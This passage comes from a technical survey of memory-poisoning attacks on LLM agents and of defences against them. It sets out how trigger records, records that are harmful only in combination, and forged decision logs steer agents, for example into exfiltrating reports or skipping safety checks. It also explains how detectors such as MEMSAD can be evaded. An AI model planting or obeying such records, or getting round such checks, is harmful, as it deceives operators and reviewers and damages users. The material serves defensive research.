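An attacker may not need to know which embedding model the agent uses. The researchers designed triggers using each of five embedding models, then tested them on the other four and on an OpenAI model that they could query but not inspect. The triggers generally still worked, and they transferred best between models trained in similar ways.

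Many newer memory systems create a different obstacle for attackers, because a language model picks out what seems worth keeping and rewrites it before storing it. The model may drop the trigger as irrelevant, reword it, or put it in a separate record from the harmful statement. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that survives this step.

In one attack, the attacker can only talk to the agent or plant text in something it will read, and adds one record in a single turn. They don't need the agent's embedding model because they can design the trigger using their own. The message joins the trigger and the harmful content in a statement that makes sense only as a whole, so the memory system tends to keep them together. The trigger resembles a name because models usually leave names unchanged when they rewrite text.

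For retrieval, the aims are almost the same as in AgentPoison. Triggered texts should lie close together and away from ordinary ones, but distance beyond a margin $\delta$ brings no further benefit. The penalty for a triggered text $x$ near an ordinary cluster centre $c_n$ is

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \lVert E(x) - c_n \rVert\big).$$

Wang and colleagues tested a personal, a medical and a financial agent, each with 2,000 unpoisoned records. The table shows the average attack success rate on triggered requests.

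| Memory | AgentPoison | MemPoison |
|---|---|---|
| Stores text as it arrives | 55% | 95% |
| A-Mem | 15% | 90% |
| LangMem | 1% | 80% |
| Mem0 | 1% | 93% |

The researchers had to adapt AgentPoison to an attacker who can only converse, so its low figures do not apply to someone who can write to the database. In a control test, they placed the same trigger beside the harmful content without the statement connecting the two. LangMem and Mem0 still stored both parts in 49% to 74% of attempts, but the attack never succeeded, because the trigger has no use if the harmful content ends up in another record.

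The model that decides what to store can also stop the attack. In Hermes Agent, an open-source agent whose model makes that decision, the attack succeeded in 71% of cases with GPT-5.4 but only 12% with Claude Opus 4.6, which stored the attacker's content 20% of the time. When a separate memory system wrote the memories and Claude only used them to answer, the attack succeeded in 88% of cases. The tests differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that the same model is much more likely to reject a message it is about to store than a memory it has retrieved.

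### Attacks that resemble ordinary requests

Without a trigger, planted records have to compete with honest ones for retrieval, but the attacker no longer has to get a phrase into anyone's request. *ER-MIA* (Piehl, Xi and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of attack on A-Mem and Mem0 using LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. The agent retrieved ten memories for each question.

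In one version, the attacker knows which question someone will ask and adds one or two records that repeat the question and give a false answer. The attacker needs no access to the language model, the embedding model or the store. The researchers measured accuracy by F1, the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. The table shows how much F1 fell relative to the same system without an attack.

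| Model | A-Mem, one record per question | A-Mem, two records | Mem0, one record per question | Mem0, two records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.2% | 46.8% | 44.1% | 53.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.5% | 61.6% | 48.4% | 53.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 48.4% | 55.5% | 51.6% | 56.7% |

The attack is simple and worked in every combination, but these numbers make its control over the agent look more precise than it is. F1 was already low before the attack, at 23.6 out of 100 for Llama with Mem0, and a lower score doesn't mean the agent gave the attacker's answer. Llama's score with A-Mem on one class of questions rose under attack, from 9.0 to 14.1. The planted records also made up roughly a tenth of the memory, because the researchers attacked every question.

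Not knowing the embedding model is much less of a problem for this attack than for triggered attacks. The attacker writes a close paraphrase of the question, and any good embedding model will place the two near each other. A-Mem and Mem0 used different embedding models in these tests, and the attack needed no adjustment for either.

In the other version, the attacker doesn't know future questions but has seen past conversations, and plants distorted copies of what the memory already holds. The researchers call this attack black-box, although it requires considerable access. With Llama, F1 fell by 6% to 27% on A-Mem and by 38% to 73% on Mem0, depending on the type of distortion. When two types were combined, F1 on Mem0 fell by 88%.

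A record can do damage without containing a false claim. One distortion only shuffled the words of the original memory, yet F1 fell by 38% on Mem0. The shuffled copies may have displaced useful memories from the ten retrieval slots or confused the model.

The attack in *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) targets a topic instead of a phrase or a single question. The attacker interacts with the agent once and plants a record with two parts: an anchor that gets the record retrieved for requests on the chosen topic, and a command that steers the answer. The anchor is designed not to depend on a particular retriever, and *InjecMEM* reports that requests on other topics were unaffected.

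### Records that are harmless one at a time

An attacker can also split an attack across several records. Suppose one stored episode treats disputed orders as closed, and another leaves closed orders out of a refund total. A company might reasonably use either convention. An agent that retrieves both will leave disputed orders out of its refund figures, although neither record contains that instruction.

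*MemIncept*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, turns this into an attack. The attacker sends a set of ordinary-looking requests, and the agent stores them. The set has to satisfy two conditions, which can be written for records $m_1, \dots, m_r$ and a victim's request $q$ as

$$\mathrm{LLM}(q, \{m_1, \dots, m_r\}) = a^{*} \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(E(q), E(m_i)) \text{ is high for every } i.$$

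The records must together lead to the attacker's outcome, and each must be similar enough to the request for the agent to retrieve it. According to the abstract, which gives no figures, the attack works much better than single-record attacks and about as well as openly malicious records, and is hard for automated filters and human reviewers to flag.

This undermines any check that examines one record at a time. Such a check gives each record a suspicion score $h(m_i)$ and accepts the record if the score is below a threshold. When every record in the set looks ordinary, all of them pass, and a stricter threshold would also reject legitimate records that look the same. Prompt injection filters, trust scores and anomaly detectors all have this weakness if they score records separately.

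Checking every combination of records in advance is not practical either, because a bank of 1,000 records contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. Checking the retrieved records together, alongside the current request, means examining only one set per task. The checker still has to recognise the harm, which in the refund example requires knowing that disputed orders belong in the total.

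An attack that needs several records is more fragile, because the agent has to retrieve all of them at once. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) tested an attack on document search that needs two planted documents. Across 50 attacks on embedding search, at least one of the documents reached the top five results in 72% of attacks, but both did in only 38%.

A benchmark also called *MemPoison* (2026) offers similar evidence. Some of its test cases split a harmful relation across several plausible records. Most of the cases that needed major repairs were of this kind, because the fragments often failed to produce the intended effect together. A set of records that an attacker can test and adjust, as in MemIncept, should work better than a fixed test case.

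### What weakens these attacks

Honest records close to the targeted requests can displace from the search results a planted record that resembles those requests, or one of a set of planted records that work together. They do little against a trigger that moves requests to a region of the embedding space with no honest records. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of honest records from 1,000 to 7,000, their single planted record still ranked first for more than 95% of triggered requests.

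Retrieving fewer records can help for the same reason, but not if the planted record is among the closest matches. In Piehl and colleagues' tests on Mem0, increasing the number of records retrieved (k) from 10 to 20 raised F1 from 23.6 to 26.1 without an attack, but lowered it from 12.0 to 11.1 under the attack on known questions. The agent retrieved a planted record for at least 98% of questions at both settings, so these results give little reason to expect that a modest cut in k would have stopped the attack.

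**Deduplication** stops attacks that depend on volume. Torres and colleagues describe an earlier attack that works only if the agent stores the same content hundreds of times, which simple deduplication would prevent. Deduplication doesn't stop a single distinctive record, and it can backfire if it compares records by their embeddings. In the refund example, a rule that rejects any new record whose similarity to an existing one is above 0.8 would keep out the planted record if the honest ones were already stored. If the planted record came first, it would cause the rule to reject all three honest ones.

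Rewording stored memories and incoming requests with a separate language model can destroy a trigger. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this reduced AgentPoison's success rate to zero, but their own attack still succeeded in 77% to 89% of cases because the rewording model usually kept its trigger, which looks like a name.

**Changing the embedding model** gives uncertain protection. MemPoison's triggers worked across many pairs of the eight embedding models tested, but less well on one called aMPNet. The researchers relate this to how crowded an embedding space is. In some models, even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity, and a few vectors can lie close to many others, a property called *hubness*. The triggers tended to work better in more crowded spaces. Eight models are too few to establish a rule, but the results suggest choosing an embedding model that gives unrelated texts low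 similarities.

In a small test on 156,777 documents from a network security company, Thornton found that planted documents designed for other collections never succeeded, while those designed with the company's own embedding model always ranked first or second. An attacker who learns which model the company uses can therefore design new documents that work. The test doesn't show why the earlier documents failed, because the collection and the embedding model both changed.

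**Mixing word search with embedding search** has the strongest single result in its favour. The usual word-search formula, BM25, ranks texts by the words they share with the request and gives rare words more weight. A text can lie close to a request in embedding space and still share few of its words. Thornton scales both scores to run from 0 to 1 and combines them as

$$\text{score} = \alpha \, v + (1 - \alpha)\, b,$$

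where $v$ is the embedding score, $b$ the BM25 score and $\alpha$ the weight on embeddings. In the 50 attacks on a collection of 67,941 security questions and answers, both planted documents reached the top five 38% of the time under embedding search alone. Under mixed search they never did, whether $\alpha$ was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

Thornton's other results are less encouraging. When the two planted documents targeted both kinds of search, they both appeared in the results in 20% to 44% of attacks. Those tests used a sample of 2,000 documents, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the 38%. On a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, both planted documents appeared in all 25 attacks under every mix. Thornton counts these attacks as failures because the documents also appeared for nearly all harmless requests and so were not stealthy. Even so, mixed search had not kept them out. All of these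 tests used document collections, so the effect on an agent's memory of episodes is still uncertain.

*Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) tests embedding search and BM25 word search separately, also on documents. Planted documents tended to do better under embedding search, but almost all of the difference came from one attack type. The benefit of word search therefore seems to depend on how the attacker wrote the text. A record that restates the victim's question, as in ER-MIA, would probably score well on both.

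Mixing BM25 scores with embedding scores can also make retrieval worse for honest users. In *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026), adding BM25 scores improved mid-quality embedding retrievers but harmed some of the best ones, because it promoted irrelevant texts that shared words with the request.

The way the software combines the two searches matters as well. Suppose a planted record was written to fool the embedding search only (the scores are invented):

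| Record | Embedding score | Word score | Mixed score, $\alpha$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| First honest record | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| Second honest record | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

If the agent takes the two records with the highest mixed scores, it gets the two honest ones. Some agents instead take the top two from each search and keep them all. This union contains the planted record, because it came first in the embedding search. If the planted record reaches the top k with probability $p_v$ in one search, $p_b$ in the other and $p_{vb}$ in both, its chance of being in the union is

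$$p_v + p_b - p_{vb},$$

which is never lower than its chance in either search alone. DataInterpreter used a union of this kind in Srivastava and He's experiment, where planted records made up 47.9% of what it retrieved, though their similarity to the test requests explains much of that. The arithmetic favours combining the scores first and then choosing the top k, so that a record has to do reasonably well in both searches.

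## Detecting planted records

Mixed search makes retrieval harder to steer, but some planted records will still get into the bank. Software can check for them when the agent writes a record, while the record is in storage, or when the agent retrieves it. A check at writing can use the source of the text, but not the requests that the record will later match. In storage, there is time to compare each record with many requests. A check at retrieval can examine the request and all the retrieved records together, but it has to be fast.

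### Counting retrievals

In the earlier example of three refund requests, the owner can easily find the planted record at their centre by running the requests as tests, retrieving two records for each, and counting how often each record appears.

| Stored record | Times retrieved |
|---|---|
| Honest record for A | 1 |
| Honest record for B | 1 |
| Honest record for C | 1 |
| Planted record | 3 |

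With $R$ test requests, $k$ records retrieved for each and $N$ records in the bank, a record is retrieved $Rk/N$ times on average. Here the average is 3 × 2 / 4 = 1.5, and the planted record is retrieved 3 times, twice the average. In a bank of 1,000 records, 500 test requests with $k = 4$ give an average of 2, so a record retrieved 60 times would stand out. Counting retrievals requires embeddings but no calls to the language model, so the owner can repeat the count every night on recent requests, or run it on a new record before the agent may use it.

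Some legitimate records will also have high counts. A note that the database stores all amounts in pence is relevant to almost every sales question. An episode about refunds will have a high count at the end of a quarter, when many people ask about them. Other records lie close to many texts only because of how the embedding model arranges them, which is the hubness described earlier. Comparing each record with others on the same subject removes some of these false alarms, but a person still has to read the rest.

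Counting how often test requests retrieve each record misses narrow attacks. A planted record that repeats one question is retrieved about as often as the honest record for that question. A record designed to be retrieved only with a trigger never appears unless a test request contains the trigger, so it looks like any honest record that hasn't been retrieved yet.

In *MEMSAD*, Gowda (2026) tested a related method that compares each new record with 16 fixed requests, called probes, and flags it if the average cosine similarity exceeds 0.19. For the refund records, the average is 0.90 for the planted record and 0.81 for each honest one, so it separates them less clearly than a count does. In three simulated attacks on a memory of 1,000 synthetic records, the method caught every AgentPoison record, 60% of the InjecMEM records and 7% of the MINJA records, and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones.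 If that memory held ten MINJA records, the owner could expect about ten false alarms and less than one correct alarm.

The perfect result on AgentPoison is less impressive than it looks, because Gowda's version of the attack starts from a text at the centre of the targeted requests, where probes are likely to find it. The original attack moves triggered requests away from ordinary ones.

### Scoring a record before the agent stores it

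MEMSAD itself also treats similarity as a warning sign, but it compares each new record with requests that users have actually made:

1. The software keeps a rolling list $H$ of recent requests.
2. For a new record $c$, it finds the highest and the average cosine similarity to those requests. The anomaly score is halfway between the two:

$$s(c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{q \in H}\cos(E(c), E(q)) + \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname*{mean}_{q \in H}\cos(E(c), E(q)).$$

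3. It computes the same score for a set of records known to be honest (50 in the main tests), which gives a mean $\hat\mu$ and a standard deviation $\hat\sigma$.
4. It rejects $c$ if $s(c) > \hat\mu + \kappa\hat\sigma$. Gowda sets $\kappa$ to 2, which gave a cut-off of 0.473 in one test.

The highest similarity helps to catch a record aimed at one request, and the average helps to catch one aimed at many.

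This causes a problem for an agent that stores episodes. Gowda's honest records were mostly reminders, preferences, facts and similar notes, which do not read like requests. An honest episode contains the request that produced it, and if that request is also in the history, the highest similarity is 1. In the refund example, the honest records then score slightly higher than the planted one:

| Record | Highest similarity | Average similarity | Anomaly score |
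|---|---|---|---|
| Each honest record | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.905 |
| Planted record | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.900 |

Any cut-off that rejects the planted record also rejects the honest ones. One remedy would be to ignore the request that produced the episode, which would lower the honest scores to 0.715 and leave the planted record at 0.90. The remedy would help less if staff asked almost the same question every month.

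**Evasion and retrieval.** Gowda claims that an attacker can't make a record less suspicious without also making it harder to retrieve. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the record's similarity to the closest request, and let the detector's score be $g(\mathcal{R})$, where $g$ always rises with $\mathcal{R}$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla g(\mathcal{R}) = g'(\mathcal{R})\,\nabla \mathcal{R},$$

so any small change to the embedding that lowers the detector's score also lowers the similarity. This is almost true by definition, because the detector measures the same similarity that the agent uses for retrieval.

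The claim is also about similarity, whereas retrieval depends on rank. Suppose the detector's cut-off is 0.80 and the closest honest record has a similarity of 0.60 to the targeted request. An attacker can get the planted record past the detector by reducing its similarity from 0.90 to 0.70. The record still ranks first.

The link is even weaker for the combined score that MEMSAD uses, because an attacker can lower that score by reducing a record's average similarity while leaving its highest similarity unchanged. Gowda argues that, under an extra assumption, lowering the score must also lower the highest similarity, but this doesn't follow. A record whose highest and average similarities are both 0.90 scores 0.90. If the average falls to 0.50, the score falls to 0.70, but the record matches the targeted request as well as before.

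**Conditions for the guarantee.** MEMSAD guarantees detection only if the planted record is much closer to the targeted request than any honest reference record is. With $s_{\text{adv}}$ as the planted record's similarity, $\bar{s}$ as the highest honest one and $\eta$ as the possible error in the cut-off, the condition is

$$s_{\text{adv}} - \bar{s} > \kappa\hat\sigma + \eta.$$

The targeted request must also appear in the history and be fairly typical of it. Gowda notes that a colluding user could break this assumption by sending requests that distort the history.

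How often MEMSAD wrongly flags honest records also depends on the requests used to set the cut-off. In one test, it flagged 9% to 14% of them when these requests came from the agent's own field, and 97% when they came from an unrelated one.

The table shows how often the simulated attacks got a planted record retrieved when no defence was in place, and what share of planted records MEMSAD caught in the main test.

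| Attack | Requests that retrieved a planted record | Planted records caught |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 100% | 0% |
| MINJA | 14% | 40% |
| InjecMEM | 7% | 20% |

MEMSAD flagged no honest records in this test. It caught every AgentPoison record once Gowda had recalibrated it with requests containing the trigger, but an owner doesn't normally know the trigger in advance. Repeating the check on stored records could help, because the history will contain the trigger after its first use, though the attack may already have worked once by then.

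The detection rate for MINJA was higher with five planted records than with ten, at 80% to 100% depending on the embedding model. But partial detection may achieve little. In a simulation of 20 agents with a shared memory, four of the five original planted records got past MEMSAD, and the poison reached 90% of the agents as quickly as without a defence. A stricter cut-off ($\kappa$ = 1) prevented the spread, but it wrongly flagged 10% of honest records in a separate test.

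Gowda also combined MEMSAD with the probes and a watermark, a statistical pattern that the software adds to the wording of legitimate records. The combination rejects a record if any of the three methods flags it, and Gowda reports that it caught every planted record without a false alarm. These figures conflict with the results for the individual methods. The probes alone wrongly flagged 1% of honest records, which the combination would also reject. Gowda also says that MINJA's records get past the watermark because the agent writes them itself. MEMSAD alone caught 40% of these records and the probes 7%, so together they can't have caught more than 47%.

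An attacker who knows how the detector works can try to evade it by replacing words with synonyms, which barely changes a record's embedding. Gowda replaced about four or five words per record, and the agent retrieved the altered records as often as before.

It is unclear how many of the altered records escaped detection, because two of Gowda's tables conflict. One gives 100% for AgentPoison, 80% for MINJA and 100% for InjecMEM, while the other implies 0%, 20% and 100%. Gowda estimates that the replacements change a record's score by at most 0.02, so they can only help a record escape if its score is already close to the cut-off. An extension, MEMSAD+, which also compares patterns of letters, caught 40% of the altered InjecMEM records but did no better than MEMSAD on the other two attacks.

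### Records that look harmless when they arrive

MEMSAD examines one record at a time, before the agent uses it. The *MemPoison* benchmark, by Gao and colleagues, tests how much such checks miss. Its 1,227 cases cover records that are harmful alone, records that are harmful only in combination, and records that affect the agent only in a particular later situation. The researchers ran the cases on ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows how often the agent's answer matched what the attacker wanted.

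| Defence | Harmful alone | Harmful in combination | Harmful when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check at writing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model as judge at writing | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Filter for unusual records | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| Preference for reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Combined defence | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

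The consistency check reduced attack success by 89% for records that were harmful alone, but by just 56% for records that were harmful only in combination and 64% for triggered records. In one combination, the attacker mentions in separate conversations that the company has two deployment environments, that the new one is faster, and what its address is, giving an address that belongs to the attacker. MemIncept exploits the same weakness.

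The researchers describe combinations and triggers as structural blind spots of checks made when a record is written. That seems right for combinations, but it overstates the problem with triggers. Their example of a triggered record tells the agent to send a blind copy of every month-end financial report to an address controlled by the attacker. A check at writing could reject that instruction before the end of the month, and the language-model judge did reduce attack success in this category by three quarters. To look harmless, a triggered record would have to state something that is reasonable in most situations and wrong in one.

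Preferring reliable sources at retrieval helped a lot with combinations, probably by keeping out one of the parts. It helped very little with the other categories. When the agent retrieved every part of a combination, the combination caused the harmful answer in 83.6% of cases.

To establish what caused the harmful answers, the researchers ran the request again without the planted material. This turned 96% of harmful answers into clean ones for single records, 89% for combinations and 92% for triggered records. A deployed agent could run a similar test by removing each retrieved record, and each pair, in turn. With four retrieved records, that means ten extra runs. The influential records this test finds wouldn't necessarily be false, because removing an honest record that the agent needs also changes the answer.

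### Comparing what the retrieved records imply

A-MemGuard, which Wei and colleagues published in 2025, compares the retrieved records with one another. According to Liu and colleagues, the agent reasons from each record separately, and A-MemGuard measures how far each line of reasoning diverges from the rest. It filters out records whose reasoning departs from the consensus and stores the faulty reasoning as a lesson for later tasks.

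Suppose the sales agent retrieves four records about refunds. Three lead it to select refunds by the date of payment, and a planted one leads it to select them by the date of the order. The planted record is the exception, so A-MemGuard removes it. The result depends on how many of the four are planted:

| Honest records | Planted records | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | The software removes the planted record |
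| 2 | 2 | There is no majority |
| 1 | 3 | The software removes the honest record |

In the last case, the software may also store a lesson that warns the agent against the correct method. The damage would then continue even after someone deleted the three planted records.

Planted records can form a consensus without being a majority of the memory bank. In the MemoryGraft experiment, a few planted records made up almost half of the records retrieved. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard works against MemoryGraft but fails against FARMA, the paper's own attack, which adds consistent forged records until they become the consensus. The paper proposes a competing defence, so an independent test would be more convincing, but its explanation of the failure follows directly from A-MemGuard's reliance on consensus.

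Honest mistakes can form a consensus too. The March and April refund episodes from the first example contain the same error, and they would outnumber a later episode with the correct method two to one.

Comparison also needs enough records. In the earlier example with k = 2, the agent always retrieves one honest and one planted record, so there is no majority. With a single record, there is nothing to compare. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark that includes an adapted version of A-MemGuard, skips the comparison in that case but doesn't treat the record as safe. Other software should do the same, because skipping the check doesn't make a record more trustworthy.

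### Limiting the influence of a planted record

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) calculates how likely a given number of planted records is to change the answer. The method starts by signing records, much as Srivastava and He proposed. In tests on 15 invented company scenarios, signing reduced the success rate of unsigned planted records to zero, from 93% to 100% without it. A filter that looked for suspicious words and unusual text left the rate at 87% to 100%.

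Sharma also presents a proof that no fixed filter that reads only the record and the request can guarantee protection, because an attacker can always write a fluent, relevant record that makes a false claim. The proof doesn't apply to a filter that can also check whether the claim is true, but an agent rarely has one.

Since signing can't stop false records that the agent itself writes, SMSR adds these steps at retrieval:

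1. The software retrieves more signed records than the agent needs, for example $m$ = 20.
2. It draws $k$ = 5 of them at random and has the agent answer from those alone. It does this five times, with a new draw each time.
3. A language model acting as a judge labels each answer correct, malicious or neither.
4. The software returns an answer with the most common label.

If $t$ of the $m$ candidates are planted, the probability that a draw contains none of them is

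$$p = \binom{m-t}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}.$$

With one planted record among 20, this is 15/20 = 0.75. Sharma assumes the worst case, in which a single planted record always corrupts the answer. The attacker then needs planted records in at least three of the five draws, which has a probability of

$$\delta = \sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i} (1-p)^i\, p^{5-i} = 0.104.$$

Under this certificate, the attack succeeds at most 10.4% of the time if the assumptions hold. The formula doesn't cover ties, such as two malicious answers, two labelled "neither" and one correct, so the software must reject the malicious answer in those cases.

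| Candidates | Planted among them | Certified maximum | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 12 | 2 | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| 13 | 3 | 94.5% | 92.7% |
| 20 | 1 | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| 20 | 2 | 40.2% | Not tested |
| 20 | 3 | 68.4% | Not tested |

Each measured figure comes from 450 trials with Claude Haiku 4.5. In another test, the attacker could only talk to the agent, which wrote and signed the false record itself. SMSR reduced attack success from 65.3% to 5.3%.

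**Dilution.** Honest records make a planted record less likely to appear in a draw. Keeping the certified maximum at or below 10% takes 21 candidates for one planted record, 39 for two and 57 for three. The draws ignore how well each candidate matches the request, so even honest records on other subjects help, which they would not do under ordinary top-k retrieval.

Random draws dilute useful knowledge in the same way. If only one of 20 candidates contains the company's refund rule, it will appear in three or more of the five draws 10.4% of the time. Sharma found that correct answers to ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%, but that test used a store of ten honest records, so each draw covered half of them. The loss could be greater with 20 records, because each draw would cover a smaller share.

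**What the attacker must not be able to do.** The certificate fails if the attacker can:

- obtain the signing key;
- get more than $t$ planted records among the candidates;
- mislead the judge.

Sharma suggests limiting how much each user can write and rejecting near-duplicates, but someone could evade both checks by using several accounts and rewording each record. The owner has to choose $t$ without knowing how many records are planted.

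The judge is the weakest part of the design. It can label a false expense limit as malicious only if it has access to the true limit or can recognise the attacker's claim. Deployed agents usually have no such judge. If they did, the software could discard the malicious answers without a vote.

Counting identical answers cannot replace the judge's labels. Honest answers tend to vary in wording while the attacker's claim stays the same, so two malicious answers can outvote three honest ones. In a single run of the 15 scenarios, the attack succeeded in 93.3% when the software counted identical answers and in 13.3% when it counted the judge's labels. Grouping answers by meaning might work without a judge that has access to the truth, but Sharma did not test that.

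Sharma also compared SMSR with a simplified stand-in for A-MemGuard, which answers once with memory and once without, and uses the answer without memory if the two differ. The attack succeeded in 3.8% of trials against the stand-in (about 17 of 450) and 8.0% against SMSR (about 36 of 450). Sharma calls these results comparable, but the stand-in probably did better. It did well because the invented company's rules were available to the model only through memory, so the two answers differed whenever a planted record had influenced the first. Genuine records about those rules would presumably make the answers differ too, and the agent would lose the benefit of its memory.

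### Adjusting for context that records share

*CAMEL*, the method in *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), changes how the agent represents and ranks records to address misleading associations in genuine memories. For example, when a task in a household simulation involves heating food, the agent retrieves memories that mention a microwave and also has to go to the microwave. It may then go there whenever a retrieved memory contains the word, even if the task is different.

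At writing, CAMEL subtracts what records from the same step have in common. If $h_m$ is a record's embedding and $\mu^{(s)}$ is the running average for step $s$, the memory stores

$$\tilde{h}_m = h_m - \mu^{(s)}.$$

At retrieval, CAMEL looks for directions $v_1, \dots, v_L$ in the embedding space along which records differ more between steps than within them. It treats these as context and gives each record an instability score:

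$$\sigma(m) = \operatorname*{median}_{\ell} \big|\langle v_\ell, \tilde{h}_m \rangle\big|.$$

A high score means the record's rank would change a lot if the request moved along those directions. CAMEL puts the most stable records first. On the household tasks with G-Memory, a graph-based memory, CAMEL raised accuracy from 83.4% to 91.0%. It also roughly halved the rates of two of the three kinds of misleading reasoning and cut the third from 57.6% to 38.3%.

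CAMEL is not a detector of planted records, and its design limits its use as one. The retrieval step reorders the top k records but removes none, so a planted record in the top k still reaches the agent. If a planted record is the only one from its step, CAMEL has no other records from which to estimate the shared context.

The researchers also tested CAMEL against attackers who knew how it works. The most damaging attack on A-Mem, which retrieves by embedding, spread misleading evidence over many steps, so that no step's average contained enough of it to subtract. The most damaging attack on G-Memory imitated a genuine chain of linked records. CAMEL can't distinguish the imitation from a genuine chain because it adjusts the records but not the links. In both cases accuracy fell moderately but stayed above that of an agent with no memory. Outperforming an agent with no memory is a low standard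 for a defence, and accuracy doesn't measure how often the attacker got a chosen result.

### Which checks belong at writing and which at retrieval

A check should run when the information it needs is available:

| When | Checks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Signature and source; limits on writes per user; rejection of openly harmful instructions; answer-free checks of the result | The software can still see where the text came from and who caused the write |
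| Storage | Retrieval counts; repeated similarity checks | New requests reveal which records the agent retrieves unusually often |
| Retrieval | Comparison of the retrieved records; limits on the influence of each; rules on which sources may affect an action | The software can see the request, the full set of records and the action the agent proposes |

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that work on defences has concentrated on retrieval. But a check at retrieval can only use a record's source if the software saved that source when it wrote the record. The system in *MemLineage* (2026) does this by signing each entry's trust label and linking the entry to the ones it came from.

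Similarity to past requests is a poor reason to reject an episode when the agent stores it, because useful episodes should resemble requests too. It is a better reason to hold the episode for review.

Checks at retrieval add computation to every request. SMSR needs ten model calls, five for the answers and five for the judge, where an unprotected agent needs one. An owner could reserve it for requests that may lead to an action the agent can't undo, such as a payment, and use source rules, which need less computation, for the rest.

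## Checking the explanation a reviewer is given

A company may require a person to approve an agent's action before the agent pays a supplier or changes the accounts. That person rarely reads the memory bank and instead reads a short explanation. If a planted record has passed the checks on writing and retrieving records, the explanation may be the person's last chance to notice it. OWASP (2025) has a separate entry, ASI09, for confident, polished explanations that lead operators to approve harmful actions.

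No published experiment appears to have poisoned the episodes behind an explanation template and then measured what reviewers did. The claim that such poisoning misleads reviewers is therefore inferred from experiments in which forged records changed an agent's actions, and from a study, unrelated to agent memory, of how people rate misleading explanations.

### From stored episodes to a sentence

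Justifying an action by its past success is an older idea than language-model agents. Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, worked with simulated robots that learn by trial and error. A robot's internal value for an action, such as −0.181, means nothing to a lay person, so they replaced it with a probability of success. In one version, the software counts how often the robot has taken an action in a given situation ($T_t$) and how many of those times the run went on to reach the goal ($T_s$). The probability is then

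$$P_s = \frac{T_s}{T_t}.$$

The robot could then explain that it went left because going left had a 73.6% chance of reaching the goal.

An explanation template does the same with episodes. The software retrieves $n$ similar cases, counts how many are recorded as successes ($s$), and fills in a fixed sentence: "Chosen because it succeeded in $s$ of $n$ similar cases."

The robots' counts were trustworthy because the simulation directly measured whether each run reached the goal, and no outsider could add runs. In an agent's memory bank, a "success" may be the agent's own generous grade or a claim in a document it read.

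Even untampered counts are flawed, because they credit every action in a successful run, including pointless detours. Over many varied runs this tends to even out, since detours occur in failed runs too, but ten episodes are too few for that. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about language-model agents. Each run is labelled only as a success or a failure, which doesn't show which of its many actions caused the result.

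### A correct count of false records

Suppose the sales agent has to report the refunds for June, and someone in finance must approve the figure before it enters the accounts. The agent adds up the refunds on orders placed in June. Its explanation reads: "Chosen because it succeeded in 9 of 10 similar cases." The reviewer looks up the ten cases:

| Origin of the cases | Cases cited | Recorded as successes | Independently verified | Verified successes |
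|---|---|---|---|---|
| One uploaded document from an untrusted source | 8 | 8 | 0 | none |
| The agent's own runs, compared with the finance ledger | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 2 | 1 |

The sentence accurately describes the memory bank, which contains ten similar cases, nine of them marked as successes. It is still false as a statement about the world, because nobody knows whether the eight cases in the document ever happened. The evidence supports only "1 of 2". A reviewer can't expose the problem by checking the sentence against the memory bank, because the two match.

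A reviewer who sees "1 of 2" knows almost nothing about the method's success rate and should treat the method as untested, rather than assume it works half the time. If every success rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, one success in two independent trials would put the true rate between 9% and 91%, with 95% probability. Nine successes in ten would narrow that range to between 59% and 98%.

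Counting by source matters even if the document is honest. Its author may have chosen eight easy months or made the same mistake in all of them. If the outcomes of cases from one source have a correlation of $r$, then $n$ such cases carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. With $r = 0.5$, the eight cases are worth 1.8, and with $r = 1$ they are worth one.

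### Reasons copied from memory

Some agents store reasons as well as results. *An Explainable Emotion Alignment Framework for LLM-Empowered Agent in Metaverse Service Ecosystem* (2025) describes an agent that stores each question with the decision it made and the reason it gave, then uses these records to produce later decisions and reasons. If a false reason enters such a store, the agent may later give it to a reviewer as its own.

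The closest experiment is in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, whose attack, FARMA, was described earlier as a way to defeat consensus checks. An attacker who can write to the store adds entries that look like the agent's own decision log. The entries claim that a safety check has already taken place elsewhere, rather than telling the agent to skip it, and later entries cite the earlier ones as precedent.

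The researchers ran each task once with an empty memory and once with the forged entries. They counted the attack as successful only if the agent acted carefully the first time and did what the attacker wanted the second time. In 50 trials per setting, the attack succeeded 100% of the time against a health-records agent with each of three models. With GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded 52% of the time against a question-answering agent and 48% against a shopping agent.

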